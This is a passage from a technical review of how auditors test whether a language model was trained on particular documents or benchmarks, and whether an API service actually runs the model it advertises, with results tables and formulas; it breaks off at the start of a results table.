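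Membership is hard to determine partly because a text can overlap with the training data without being in it. On average, 32.5% of the seven-word sequences in the unseen Wikipedia passages also occurred somewhere in the training set. Duan and colleagues also changed a few tokens in member texts, and the scores classified these near-copies as non-members, often more confidently than they did real non-members.

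Earlier papers had reported much better results, but many had tested their scores on flawed datasets. WikiMIA, for instance, uses Wikipedia pages about events from before 2017 as members and pages from after 2023 as non-members. The two groups differ in subject and vocabulary, so a classifier can separate them without access to the audited model. In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) built such "blind" classifiers for eight published datasets, and the classifiers beat the best reported attack on every one.

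On WikiMIA, the best attack identified 43.2% of members at a 5% false positive rate. A rule that only looked for dates identified 52.3%, and a classifier that used only the words in each passage identified 94.7%. Even a gap of one month was detectable. In a dataset of scientific papers from February and March 2023, the March papers were about 25 times as likely to contain "GPT-4" or a file name connected with a conference deadline that month.

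In *Synthetic Data Can Mislead Evaluations*, Naseh and Mireshghallah (2025) warn against using machine-generated text in place of missing non-members, because membership tests misclassify it as training data.

A fairer test uses the order in which a model saw its data. Pythia's developers shuffled the training examples, so those seen before and after any point in the run come from the same distribution. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses Pythia checkpoints from step 97,000, with earlier examples as members and later ones as non-members. Blind classifiers had AUROCs close to 0.5, as they should. Six attacks on five models of up to 2.8 billion parameters also scored close to 0.5, with AUROCs from 0.487 to 0.513. The standard errors were about 0.013, so the test could have missed a very small effect.

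Wang and colleagues also point out that Duan and colleagues removed non-members that overlapped heavily with the training data. This makes the remaining non-members unusual, which may explain the GitHub exception. On some splits of Duan and colleagues' benchmark, a word-counting classifier reaches an AUROC of up to 0.86.

### Thousands of reference models

These near-chance results could mean that the scores were weak or that there was little to find. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues tried to separate the two explanations in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025) by running LiRA at a scale no one had tried before. They trained more than 4,000 models with the GPT-2 architecture, from 10 million to 1 billion parameters, on C4, a public collection of web pages. In the largest setting, each model trained on about half of a pool of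 100 million documents.

Most experiments used 128 reference models per attack. Doubling that to 256 raised the AUROC by only 0.2%. In the main experiment, each model trained for one pass over its data, with 20 tokens per parameter, a common ratio for getting the most from a computing budget.

| Parameters (millions) | 10 | 85 | 140 | 302 | 489 | 604 | 1,018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.592 | 0.699 | 0.683 | 0.689 | 0.547 | 0.654 | 0.553 |

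LiRA clearly beat chance, so part of the problem was that the earlier scores were weak. But it still stayed below 0.7, even though it needs far more computing power than almost any auditor could obtain. There was also no steady trend with model size. When Hayes and colleagues instead trained every model on the same 8.3 million documents, larger models were consistently easier to attack.

Repeating the data had a much larger effect.

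| Parameters (millions) | Training documents | Passes completed | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 44 | 2.2 million | 1 | 0.620 |
| 44 | 1.1 million | 2 | 0.744 |
| 140 | 7 million | 1 of 10 | 0.573 |
| 140 | 7 million | 10 of 10 | 0.797 |
| 140 | 524,000 | 1 of 20 | 0.604 |
| 140 | 524,000 | 2 of 20 | 0.864 |
| 140 | 524,000 | 3 of 20 | 0.944 |
| 140 | 524,000 | 13 of 20 | close to 1 |

The two 44-million-parameter models processed the same number of tokens, so the increase in AUROC from 0.620 to 0.744 comes from training on half as many documents twice. But at the very low false positive rates needed for confident accusations, the attack had less power after the second pass than after the first.

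Dataset size also mattered in single-pass training. For the 140-million-parameter model, the AUROC peaked at 0.753 with about 1 million documents and fell below 0.7 for much smaller and much larger datasets.

LiRA's results for individual documents were unstable. Hayes and colleagues used it to attack many models trained on different random samples from one pool, and recorded how often it identified each document when that document was in the training sample. The average was 54.3%, barely better than chance. For a typical document, the result varied between models with a standard deviation of 14 percentage points. Whether the attack identifies a particular document therefore depends partly on chance details of the training run, such as the order of the data. Longer documents and those with unusual vocabulary tended to be easier to identify.

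### What one exposure leaves behind

In Hayes and colleagues' largest run, the model saw each of about 51 million documents once. A single document has little influence on one weight update, and hundreds of thousands of further updates may follow. The model also learns much of the same content from documents on similar subjects, so the surprisal of unseen documents falls too. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026), which is not specific to language models, reports that LiRA's success closely tracks the ratio of a model's loss on unseen data to its loss on training data. After one pass over a very large corpus, the two losses are nearly equal.

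Banaei and colleagues measured the trace of a single document by re-running the last 50 billion tokens of the initial training of OLMo 2 1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. They assembled 7,814 pairs of documents matched by source, length and difficulty, and chose one from each pair at random to insert into the training data. The reference model came from the institute's original run, which used the same data in the same order apart from the insertions, so it was a closer comparison than any real auditor would have.

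The main results cover 4,832 pairs of documents that the model had not seen before. The researchers inserted one document from each pair into the training data once. Training raised the inserted document's log-likelihood by an average of 0.0221 nats per token more than its partner's, which makes each token about 2% more probable. The inserted document gained more than its partner in 85% of pairs. Yet the AUROC was only 0.767, and at a false positive rate of 1% the reference score identified 3.8% of members. The effect varied too much across pairs for reliable detection, with a standard deviation of 0.0309.

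A gain of 0.0221 nats per token adds up to 22 nats over 1,000 tokens, a likelihood ratio in the billions. Even a ratio that large isn't conclusive evidence that the model trained on a document, because the unseen partners also gained an average of 0.0243 nats per token from the model's training on related documents. Among arXiv papers, which supplied 90% of the inserted tokens, the unseen papers gained 0.042 nats per token, and training on a paper itself added only 0.023 more.

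The experiment also allows a comparison of the scores on the same documents.

| Score | AUROC | Power at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| zlib | 0.517 | 1.2% |
| Loss | 0.519 | 1.4% |
| Min-K% | 0.527 | 1.3% |
| Min-K%++ | 0.559 | 1.5% |
| Mean of entropy minus surprisal | 0.566 | 1.6% |
| Reference score, model from before the 50 billion tokens | 0.603 | 1.3% |
| Reference score, same data in another order | 0.745 | 3.7% |
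| Reference score, original run | 0.767 | 3.8% |

The first five scores use only the audited model and do little better than chance. The best of the five is the numerator of z, averaged over tokens with its sign reversed. Using a close reference model helps far more than refining the formula, although dividing each document's reference score by its estimated standard error raised power from 3.8% to 8.8%.

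In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) found a different ranking. They tested OLMo 2 models of 1 to 32 billion parameters on members and non-members matched by vocabulary and, where possible, by quality and date. The zlib score was the best of 15 methods that need no labeled examples, with an average AUROC of 0.68. Min-K% averaged 0.66 and Min-K%++ only 0.56. Shi and colleagues suggest that standardizing each token removes part of the membership signal. Another possibility is that their members were slightly easier texts, since, unlike Banaei and colleagues, they did not match the groups by difficulty. This would raise the AUROC of loss and Min-K% for reasons unrelated to training.

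Banaei and colleagues also scored the documents at regular points during the run to track how the effect of training on them faded. Documents inserted in the first 4,000 of 23,852 updates initially gained up to 0.084 nats per token but kept at most 21% of that gain. Those inserted after update 20,000 gained only 0.022 but kept 82%. Both groups ended with a gain of about 0.018 nats per token. The early gains were larger because the weight updates shrank steadily to zero over the run. Hayes and colleagues found that documents seen late in training were easier to identify, perhaps because the updates in their run shrank only to a tenth of the maximum size.

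### Where the trace is stronger

Repetition makes the biggest difference. Banaei and colleagues inserted some arXiv papers several times, and the average gain grew almost exactly in proportion to the number of copies.

| Copies | Average gain (nats per token) | Power at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.023 | 6% |
| 2 | 0.040 | 14% |
| 4 | 0.080 | 41% |
| 8 | 0.159 | 79% |
| 32 | 0.726 | 100% |

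The power figures for repeated papers are rough because each row uses about 100 pairs, or 40 for 32 copies. But an article that many websites have reprinted is a much better candidate for an audit than one that appeared once. Even at eight copies, the reliability of a flag depends on how many of the candidates are members. If only 0.2% are, 13% of the flagged papers would have been in the training data.

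Fine-tuning data, the smaller sets that developers use to adapt a model after its initial training, may be harder to detect than its reputation suggests. Duan and colleagues note that much of the earlier success came from models trained for more than 10 passes over the data, and modern fine-tuning often involves fewer. OLMo 2 1B, for example, is trained for two passes over its example conversations. Shi and colleagues found that even the better attacks averaged only about 0.6 on such data across the OLMo 2 models. The same attacks averaged 0.50 on the data used to train the models on which of two answers people prefer.

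Curated mathematics problems were far easier to detect. The better attacks averaged 0.88 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and 0.90 on a version with worked solutions. On GSM8K, five of the attacks averaged 0.97 for OLMo 2 32B and 0.99 for the newer OLMo 3 32B. The models may have learned the problems unusually well because related versions appeared at several stages of training. The number of copies does not explain the result, because scores reached only 0.62 on ordinary web pages with nine copies each.

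Short, formulaic texts can also be detectable when the reference model is close enough. With a separate cut-off for each source, Banaei and colleagues detected 52% of posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange at a 1% false positive rate, compared with 5.5% of full arXiv papers. The average gain per token was similar, but the posts' scores varied less. Much of this advantage disappeared when they turned the model into a chat assistant using the official recipe. The AUROC for StackExchange posts fell from 0.96 to 0.75, although 89% of the average gain across all sources remained.

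These results give little support to an accusation about a single document that the model was trained on only once. Zhang, Das and colleagues go further in a 2025 position paper, arguing that membership inference cannot prove that a model was trained on someone's data.

Combining several documents gives much stronger evidence. Banaei and colleagues needed only 13 matched pairs to detect training with 80% power at a 5% false positive rate when the original run was the reference model, and 87 when the reference was the model from before the 50 billion tokens. Matching is essential, as they found when they compared 13 unseen arXiv papers with unseen StackExchange posts and the test wrongly identified the papers as training data in more than 99.9% of trials.

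## Was this benchmark in the training data?

A developer who trained on one benchmark item probably trained on many, so an auditor can average the weak signal from each item over hundreds or thousands of items.

Suppose a membership score has an AUROC of 0.55, which is nearly useless for a single item. If the scores are normally distributed, the mean scores of members and non-members differ by 0.18 standard deviations. With 1,000 items in each group, the standard error of that difference is 0.045, so the gap is about four standard errors, which chance would almost never produce.

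Averaging rules out chance, but not other explanations, such as the suspect set having slightly easier items. The main methods differ in what they use as a fair comparison.

### Unseen items of the same kind

LLM Dataset Inference, the method of Maini and colleagues, compares the suspect items with items of the same kind that the developer cannot have seen, such as an author's unpublished drafts. It has four steps:

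1. The auditor splits both sets at random into a part A and a part B, and computes 52 membership scores for every item. These include loss, Min-K%, zlib, comparisons with four reference models, and the change in perplexity when the auditor adds typos or swaps synonyms.
2. On part A, a linear regression learns how to weight the scores so that suspect items come out near 0 and unseen items near 1.
3. The auditor applies those weights to part B, so that each item has a single number. A one-sided t-test then asks whether the suspect items average lower than the unseen ones. Its result is a p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if the null hypothesis is true.
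4. The auditor repeats the procedure with ten random splits and combines the p-values as $1 - \prod_i (1 - p_i)$. A combined value below 0.1 counts as evidence of training.

The method uses a regression because no single score works on every kind of text. For example, scores based on altered text helped with web pages from Common Crawl but not with OpenWebText2, another web collection, where perplexity was more useful.

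On Pythia 12B, the combined p-value was below 0.1 for all 20 parts of the Pile, and often below 10⁻³⁰. It never fell below 0.1 when Maini and colleagues compared two sets of unseen text. This is partly because of the formula, which can't give a combined value lower than the highest of the ten p-values it combines.

But the regression learns any difference between the two sets, whether or not training caused it. Testing on part B guards against overfitting but doesn't rule out a real difference in wording or difficulty. Zhao, Maini and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data*, showed that even a slight difference can cause a false positive. They collected 1,400 posts by one blogger, shuffled them, and fine-tuned a small Pythia model on 450 of them. They compared two groups of posts that the model had never seen. The method wrongly detected training in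 all five versions of the test, with p-values of 0.002 or less, although a text classifier could barely tell the groups apart (AUROC 0.52 to 0.59).

Zhao and colleagues attribute this to differences in topic and vocabulary between posts. The t-test also treats passages as independent evidence, even though passages from the same post are not independent.

### A generated comparison set

Most benchmarks and authors have no suitable unseen text in reserve, so Zhao and colleagues generate it with a method called Post-Hoc Dataset Inference. They cut the suspect documents into passages of at most 64 tokens, shuffle them and fine-tune a language model on one portion. They split each remaining passage into a beginning and an ending, and the model writes a new ending for each beginning. The real endings are the suspect set and the generated ones are the comparison set.

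Asking GPT-4 to paraphrase the documents did not work. A classifier separated the paraphrases from the originals with an AUROC of 0.99, partly because GPT-4 overused words such as "remarkable" and "moreover". The AUROC was only 0.52 with generated endings.

Even a small difference can mislead a pooled test, and generated text tends to have low surprisal, which membership scores mistake for training. Zhao and colleagues correct for this with two classifiers that both try to tell real endings from generated ones. One uses only the text. The other also uses membership scores from the audited model. Write $c(x)$ for the probability a classifier gives that an ending is generated, $x$ for a real ending and $\tilde{x}$ for its generated partner. The test asks whether

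$$\mathbb{E}\left[c_{\text{comb}}(\tilde{x}) - c_{\text{comb}}(x)\right] > \mathbb{E}\left[c_{\text{text}}(\tilde{x}) - c_{\text{text}}(x)\right]$$

If the audited model trained on the real endings, its scores should make the combined classifier more accurate than one that uses only the text; otherwise, they should make no difference.

On the blog posts, this gave a p-value of 0.01 for posts in the training data and 0.13 for the others. On 16 parts of the Pile, the test classified every set correctly at a cut-off of 0.05. But four of the 16 unseen sets had p-values between 0.06 and 0.09, so the test would have wrongly classified them as training data at the cut-off of 0.1 that Maini and colleagues used.

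### Examples from the same dataset

CoDeC needs no comparison set, because the audited model serves as its own baseline. Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*, compute each item's average log probability per token twice, first alone and then with another item $c$ from the same dataset in front of it:

$$\Delta(x) = \frac{1}{n}\log p(x \mid c) - \frac{1}{n}\log p(x)$$

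Zawalski and colleagues skip the first ten tokens, where the switch between texts matters most, and average over five random choices of $c$. The CoDeC score is the share of items for which $\Delta$ is negative, which means the example made the model less confident. They treat scores above 80% as strong evidence of contamination, scores below 60% as no evidence, and scores in between as ambiguous.

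An example from an unfamiliar dataset should help a model predict other text from that dataset. If the model was trained on the dataset, the example should add little and disrupt its recall of memorized word sequences. Pythia 1.4B was not trained on GSM8K, and putting a problem about ticket prices before one about boys and girls in a class raised its confidence in most tokens of the second problem. It was trained on arXiv papers, and putting one physics abstract before another lowered its confidence in nearly every token of the second abstract.

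Across 13 models with known training data, CoDeC separated seen from unseen datasets with an AUROC of 0.999, compared with 0.90 for zlib and 0.76 for loss. These figures are for whole datasets, and the unseen ones, such as new benchmarks and system logs, were mostly different kinds of text from the seen ones.

CoDeC measures something closer to familiarity with a type of text than to memory of particular items. OLMo 7B's scores had almost reached their final values about 2% of the way through training, before the model had seen most of its training data. Fine-tuning Pythia on part of MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark, also produced high scores on MMLU questions the model had not seen.

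The score can also be high for reasons other than training on the dataset. GPT-OSS-20B scored above 99% on every dataset because it kept predicting that the text would end and switch to a chat format. Models that scored below 20% on each of four unrelated datasets scored around 50% on a mixture of them. Zawalski and colleagues therefore advise auditors to compare several models on the same dataset, including one that cannot have trained on it.

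### Inflated performance

*ConStat* (Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev, 2024) redefines contamination as a benchmark score higher than the model's performance on similar tasks would predict, whatever the cause. The test needs only the model's answers, so it works on closed models whose probabilities are unavailable.

The auditor tests a group of other models on both the benchmark and a similar set of questions, then fits a curve that predicts a model's benchmark score from its score on the similar questions. This corrects for differences in difficulty between the two sets. In an illustrative example, the audited model gets 60% on the similar questions, so the curve predicts 37% on the benchmark. Its actual score is 72%, so the estimated inflation is 35 percentage points. The auditor resamples the models and the questions to compute a p-value.

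Dekoninck and colleagues fine-tuned 61 models on benchmark items or rephrasings of them. Their contamination test, ConStat, used new questions written by GPT-4 Turbo for comparison. It detected 98% of these models, and its estimates of how much their scores were inflated closely followed the true values. It also estimated that Mistral-7B's GSM8K score was inflated by 8 points.

Developers can inflate a benchmark score by using it to choose among many model versions, so a positive result does not show that the items were in the training data. A model can also train on a benchmark without gaining from it, so a negative result does not show that they were absent. The result also depends on which benchmark is used for comparison. Microsoft's Phi-2 had a GSM8K score that appeared inflated by 36 points when compared with its score on MathQA, a multiple-choice test. Dekoninck and colleagues suspect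 that the gap arose mainly because GSM8K lets a model reason before answering and MathQA did not.

### Twenty-five models, 335 verdicts

The developers of the three likelihood methods tested them mainly on large, well-documented collections of training text. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, from June 2026, tested them on data closer to what a benchmark auditor would have. It covers 25 models of up to 27 billion parameters, including OLMo 2, medical models and PLLuM, a family of Polish models. Of 335 verdicts on whether a model had trained on a given dataset, 201 were correct, or 60%.

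| Method | Correct verdicts | Main failure |
|---|---|---|
| LLM Dataset Inference | 105 of 144 (73%) | Mistook differences between splits for training, and missed specialized datasets |
| Post-Hoc Dataset Inference | 25 of 47 (53%) | Had too few items to train its generator |
| CoDeC | 71 of 144 (49%) | Could not separate a training split from a test split |

These counts treat CoDeC's ambiguous results as wrong. The model had not trained on the data in about two-thirds of the cases, so an auditor who always answered "no" would have been right more often than the three methods combined.

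**Distribution shift.** LLM Dataset Inference did well on Pythia, with 28 of 32 verdicts correct. It did worse on OLMo 2, whose later training included the training split of GSM8K but not those of MMLU or DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark. The method flagged all three training splits at all three model sizes, so six of its nine positive verdicts were false. The likely cause is that a benchmark's training and test splits can differ in difficulty, style or construction. The method made the same error on PLLuM's alignment data, flagging the training split for every version of the model, including five base versions that had not yet been trained on it.

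It also missed many cases where a model had been trained on a benchmark. It failed to detect MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, in any of the seven medical models.

Post-Hoc Dataset Inference can fail when it has too few items. It detected only one of the 19 cases in which a model had trained on the data, and most of its correct verdicts were on data the model had not seen. With 2,000 documents from each source, the generator's imitations were so poor that a text classifier could tell them from the originals with an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.90, and the membership scores added almost nothing. When the evaluators used Zhao and colleagues' own generated text, from generators trained on nearly all of each source, that AUROC fell to between 0.51 and 0.57. Correct verdicts on the Pile rose from 12 to 23 out of 32, with no false positives, but the method still missed 9 of the 16 training splits.

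Many developers openly and legitimately train on a benchmark's training split, so the auditor wants to know whether a model trained on the test split. CoDeC gave every Pile split a score above 80%, whether or not Pythia had trained on it. For the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, it did not flag the GSM8K training questions, which the model had trained on, but did flag the test questions, which it had not.

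A benchmark's training and test splits can sometimes be told apart. Zawalski and colleagues report that a small version of Qwen2.5 had a contamination score of 100% on GSM8K's training questions and 27% on its test questions. Qwen2.5's developers had trained on the training questions and removed material that overlapped with the test questions. But the 72-billion-parameter version scored only 45% on the same training questions, too low to count as evidence of contamination under the usual cut-off.

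The evaluation was not entirely fair to the methods. It used 4 membership scores for LLM Dataset Inference instead of 52, and learned their weights from 250 items per side instead of 1,000. Its generated endings were 128 tokens long, although Zhao and colleagues had kept passages to 64 because longer ones were less convincing. It also applied fixed cut-offs to CoDeC, without the recommended comparison across models. Better settings might have reduced the misses, but a test split would still not be a fair comparison for a training split.

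### Paraphrases and missing questions

Likelihood methods work best when the training data contained the items word for word. For a question $q$ and its answer $a$:

$$\log p(q, a) = \log p(q) + \log p(a \mid q)$$

Training on an exact copy raises both terms, because it makes each token more probable after the exact tokens before it. Training on a paraphrase raises the probability of different wording. The model may learn the solution just as well, so the second term can rise substantially, but much less of the effect carries over to the original wording of the question.

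If the training data included only the answer, as in an answer key or a forum post, the first term rises little or not at all, and the second rises only if the model connects the answer to the question. A test that scores only the question text would therefore miss this kind of leak. If the training data included the questions without their solutions, only the first term rises directly. That could explain why several models had high CoDeC scores on the problems in MATH-500, a mathematics benchmark, while no model scored high on the solutions. But the solutions are also a different kind of text, which could explain the difference too.

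Methods differ in how well they handle paraphrases. *Self-Comparison for Dataset-Level Membership Inference in Large (Vision-)Language Models* (2024) compares a model's likelihoods before and after paraphrasing the suspect items. This suits verbatim copies, since a model trained on paraphrases should show a smaller drop in likelihood. CoDeC scores stayed high when Zawalski and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia on rephrased benchmarks, as expected of a measure of familiarity, but changes to labels or spacing lowered them.

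ConStat's results depend on which comparison questions it uses. On GSM8K, models trained on rephrased items did equally well on other rephrasings, so comparing against those did not reveal the contamination. The models did worse on entirely new questions, and comparing against these detected all but one of the 18 contaminated models in the study.

### Reasoning models

A reasoning model writes out a long chain of steps before its answer. Developers rarely publish the chains they train such models on, so an auditor has the benchmark's question and final answer but not most of the text the model trained on.

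In *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested ten detectors in this situation. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on half the questions from each of six science and mathematics benchmarks, along with worked solutions from a stronger model. This supervised training raised average accuracy to 47.2%, compared with 38.4% for a model trained only on other material. They then applied reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, using questions from outside the benchmarks. The detectors scored eight of the model's own responses to each question.

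| Detector | AUROC after supervised training | AUROC after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| LiRA | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| Loss | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Min-K% | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Max-K% (most probable tokens) | 0.70 | 0.52 |
| Reference score | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| CDD (similarity of responses) | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| zlib | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| Verbatim (reproduction of text) | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Neighborhood | 0.51 | 0.50 |
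| Min-K%++ | 0.50 | 0.44 |

Half of the detectors were close to chance from the start. After reinforcement learning, the others lost between 7 and 17 points, but the contaminated model kept most of the benefit of contamination. It averaged 45.6%, compared with 40.5% for a model trained on clean data at both stages. More supervised training on clean data did not hide the contamination, so forgetting alone does not explain the detectors' losses.

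Wang and colleagues attribute the effect to a common safeguard in reinforcement learning that limits how far any one response can change the model. Their analysis suggests that, under this limit, the model's confidence in correct answers to unseen questions catches up with its confidence on seen ones. When they removed the limit, the loss detector's AUROC fell by 2 points instead of 14.

These results are for single questions, and two of the six benchmarks have only 30 questions each. Pooling results across questions could recover some of the lost power. With 100 seen and 100 unseen questions, an AUROC of 0.61 is nearly three standard errors above chance. But Wang and colleagues had kept half of each benchmark out of training, and an outside auditor usually has no unseen half for comparison.

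Contamination was even harder to detect when it happened in the final stage of training. Wang and colleagues took four models that could already reason well and trained them on the benchmark questions. Average accuracy rose by 3 to 12 points, yet no detector averaged an AUROC above 0.66 on any of the models. The models' confidence had risen about as much on similar unseen questions as on the ones they had trained on. Wang and colleagues ask developers to release more checkpoints from each stage of training, which would let auditors test a model before later stages make contamination harder to detect.

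## Is this service running the model it names?

A company that serves a language model pays for computing power on every request, but the customer sees only the response. The company can cut costs by answering with an older or smaller model, or with a heavily quantized copy of the right one, which stores each weight in fewer bits (for example, 4 instead of 16). *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) distinguishes substitution, in which another model answers every request, from dilution, in which it answers only a fraction. Dilution saves less money but is harder to detect, because most responses are genuine.

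### Evidence from live services

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, studied "shadow APIs", third-party services that resell access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 without documenting where the answers come from. Many of their users are researchers in countries where the official providers restrict access. Zhang and colleagues traced 17 such services through the code of 187 research papers, then audited eight models at each of three popular services.

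Their main test used LLMmap, a tool that sends crafted questions and finds the known model whose answers are most similar. For 11 of the 24 endpoints (46%), the closest match was not the advertised model. Two services that sold GPT-5 gave answers closest to GLM-4-9B, a small open model. Two that sold DeepSeek's reasoning model appeared to run DeepSeek's non-reasoning model instead.

In four of the 11 cases, the closest match was a larger or newer model than the advertised one, such as GPT-5 instead of GPT-5-mini, so cost-cutting does not explain all of them. Some of these may be LLMmap errors. In a check with known models, it wrongly flagged 3% of honest cases and missed 5% of substitutions, but the honest cases covered only three models.

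Poor answers do not prove substitution either. On MedQA's medical questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 84% through Google's own service and about 37% through each of the three shadow services. Yet LLMmap identified the model as Gemini 2.5 Flash at all three, so they may have run the right model with different settings. Serious faults can also be accidents. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter et al., 2025) cites a bug in Anthropic's own service that went unnoticed for weeks. The bug kept the software from choosing the most likely tokens, and some answers to English questions contained Thai or Chinese characters.

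### Comparing two sets of responses

If the claimed model has open weights, an auditor can run a trusted copy of it as the reference model. The auditor then has to compare the service's output distribution with the reference model's. Comparing a single answer from each proves little, because two copies of the same model can sample different text for the same request.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collect several responses to each prompt from the service and several from the trusted copy. They measure the similarity of two responses to the same prompt, $k(y, y')$, by counting the positions at which both have the same token. With $P$ for the trusted copy and $Q$ for the service, the test estimates a distance called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

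$$\text{MMD}(P, Q) = \mathbb{E}_{y, y' \sim P}[k(y, y')] + \mathbb{E}_{y, y' \sim Q}[k(y, y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim P,\, y' \sim Q}[k(y, y')]$$

If $P$ and $Q$ are the same, the three averages are equal and the MMD is zero. If they differ, responses from one source tend to resemble each other more than they resemble responses from the other source, which makes the MMD positive. To find out how large the MMD can be by chance, the auditor repeats the calculation many times with both sets drawn from the trusted copy.

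In simulations, each model wrote ten continuations of up to 50 tokens for each of 25 fragments of Wikipedia articles. At a false positive rate of 5%, the test had a median power of 77% against quantized and watermarked versions of five models. It was much weaker at telling 16-bit from 32-bit weights. When one model replaced another entirely, power was 100% for most pairs and about 75% for pairs within the Llama family.

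In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints at nine companies that served Meta's Llama models. They flagged the 11 endpoints whose responses differed from those of both the 32-bit and the 16-bit version of Meta's weights. Perplexity's copy of Llama-3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Perplexity may still have been running Llama-3 8B, because its responses were less varied than the reference copy's, which could happen if the service ignored the requested temperature.

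### Ranking each response

Asking the same question ten times is unusual, so a dishonest provider could notice it and answer those requests with the model it names. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) therefore sends each prompt only once and takes its prompts from real ChatGPT conversations.

For each prompt $i$, the auditor collects one response from the service and generates $m = 100$ responses with the trusted copy. The trusted copy then scores all 101 responses by LogRank, the average logarithm of each token's rank. If the service's response scores $s_i$ and the local ones score $s_{i1}, \dots, s_{im}$, its percentile is:

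$$r_i = \frac{1}{m}\left(\#\{j : s_{ij} < s_i\} + U_i \cdot \#\{j : s_{ij} = s_i\}\right)$$

The random number $U_i$, between 0 and 1, breaks ties. If the service runs the claimed model with the same settings, its response is just one more draw from the same distribution, and $r_i$ is about equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The auditor sorts the percentiles of all $n$ prompts, writes $r_{(i)}$ for the $i$-th smallest, and measures how far they are from an even spread with the Cramér–von Mises statistic:

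$$\omega^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(r_{(i)} - \frac{i - 0.5}{n}\right)^2 + \frac{1}{12n}$$

Zhu and colleagues chose LogRank after comparing it with four other scores, including log-likelihood and entropy. It separated models from their substitutes most reliably.

They then averaged the test's power over every substitution rate from 0 to 100%, using 100 requests per audit. Against 4-bit copies, the average was 0.39 for Gemma-2-9B, 0.59 for Mistral-7B and 0.64 for Llama-3.2-3B. The MMD test with the same number of requests reached 0.21, 0.50 and 0.63. Neither test reliably detected 8-bit copies, averaging at most 0.16.

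On a live endpoint for Mistral-7B, the MMD test reported a difference in every trial and the rank test in only 19%. The service had dropped the space at the start of each response, which shifted every character by one position. After Zhu and colleagues restored the space, the MMD test reported a difference in 21% of trials.

Percentiles are less useful when a service substitutes only a few responses. With 100 local responses for comparison, a response from another model can only reach the top 1%, however unusual it is, and one in a hundred responses from the named model will too.

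### Allowing for honest settings

Zhu and colleagues ran both tests on the assumption that the service and the trusted copy use the same settings. In practice, providers choose their own settings, often without documenting them.

The three-token model from the first section shows how much a temperature mismatch matters. At a temperature of 1, the tokens a, b and c have probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 changes these to 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02. Suppose an honest service runs at 0.5 and the auditor scores its 100-token responses at 1. Their average z is then −4.5 instead of 0, and a foreign response would have to be much more surprising than an honest one to exceed 3. If the service runs at 1 and the auditor scores at 0.5, a typical response has a z of 7.7, and nearly every honest response looks foreign.

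*API-TAIL* avoids this by estimating the temperature from the responses themselves. The auditor divides the model's raw outputs by a temperature $T$ before applying the softmax. The standardized surprisal of each response $r$ then depends on $T$ and becomes $z_r(T)$. The auditor tries every temperature from 0.30 to 1.80 in steps of 0.01 and keeps the one that brings the sum of the scores closest to zero:

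$$\hat{T} = \arg\min_T \left|\sum_{r=1}^{N} z_r(T)\right|$$

A provider's settings affect all $N$ responses in the batch, so one fitted temperature can account for most of the shift. A substitute model that answers a tenth of the requests affects the fit less. Replacing 10% of short Qwen3.8-27B responses with responses from an older release raised the average fitted temperature only from 0.50 to 0.57.

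After fitting the temperature, the auditor counts the responses that are still too surprising:

$$K = \#\{r : z_r(\hat{T}) > 3\}$$

The limit for this count, $\tau$, comes from a list $C$ of 16 to 19 configurations that an honest provider might use. For each configuration $c$, the auditor generates responses with the trusted copy, simulates 2,000 honest audits and finds the 95th percentile of the count, $q_{0.95}(K \mid c)$. The highest of these percentiles becomes the limit:

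$$\tau = \max_{c \in C} q_{0.95}(K \mid c)$$

The audit flags a service when $K > \tau$. Apart from simulation error, this threshold keeps the false positive rate at or below 5% for every configuration on the list, but not necessarily for others.

Whether an honest provider passes can depend on the choice of list. Some services apply penalties that make a model less likely to reuse tokens already in its response. Short-response audits wrongly flagged the Qwen developer's own endpoint 3.5% of the time when the list included these penalties and 26.9% of the time when it didn't.

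The list also defines what counts as cheating. Because it includes 8-bit or 4-bit copies of the claimed model, *API-TAIL* deliberately tolerates some of the compression that Gao and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues try to detect. A customer who objects to a 4-bit copy would have to remove the 4-bit configurations from the list and recalculate the limit.

How the temperature is fitted also affects power. The standard statistical method, which chooses the temperature that makes the responses most probable, gives more weight to long and unpredictable responses and leaves more outliers among honest responses under settings such as penalties. On long Qwen responses, it raised the limit from 5 to 10 and cut power from 0.69 to about 0.06.

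### The October 2026 results

The researchers tested *API-TAIL* on 26 endpoints that they considered honest, 17 for Qwen3.8-27B and 9 for Gemma-4-31B-it. For short responses, they set the temperature to 0.5, limited the length to 30 tokens and turned reasoning off. For long responses, they allowed up to 400 tokens and left the sampling settings to the provider. With 200 requests per audit, the highest false positive rate at any endpoint was 0.069, for long Gemma responses. Every other rate was 0.035 or lower.

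To measure power, the researchers mixed real responses from substitute models with responses from their own copy of the claimed model. The table gives the power at a 10% substitution rate with 200 requests.

| Claimed model | Substitute | Short responses | Long responses |
|---|---|---|---|
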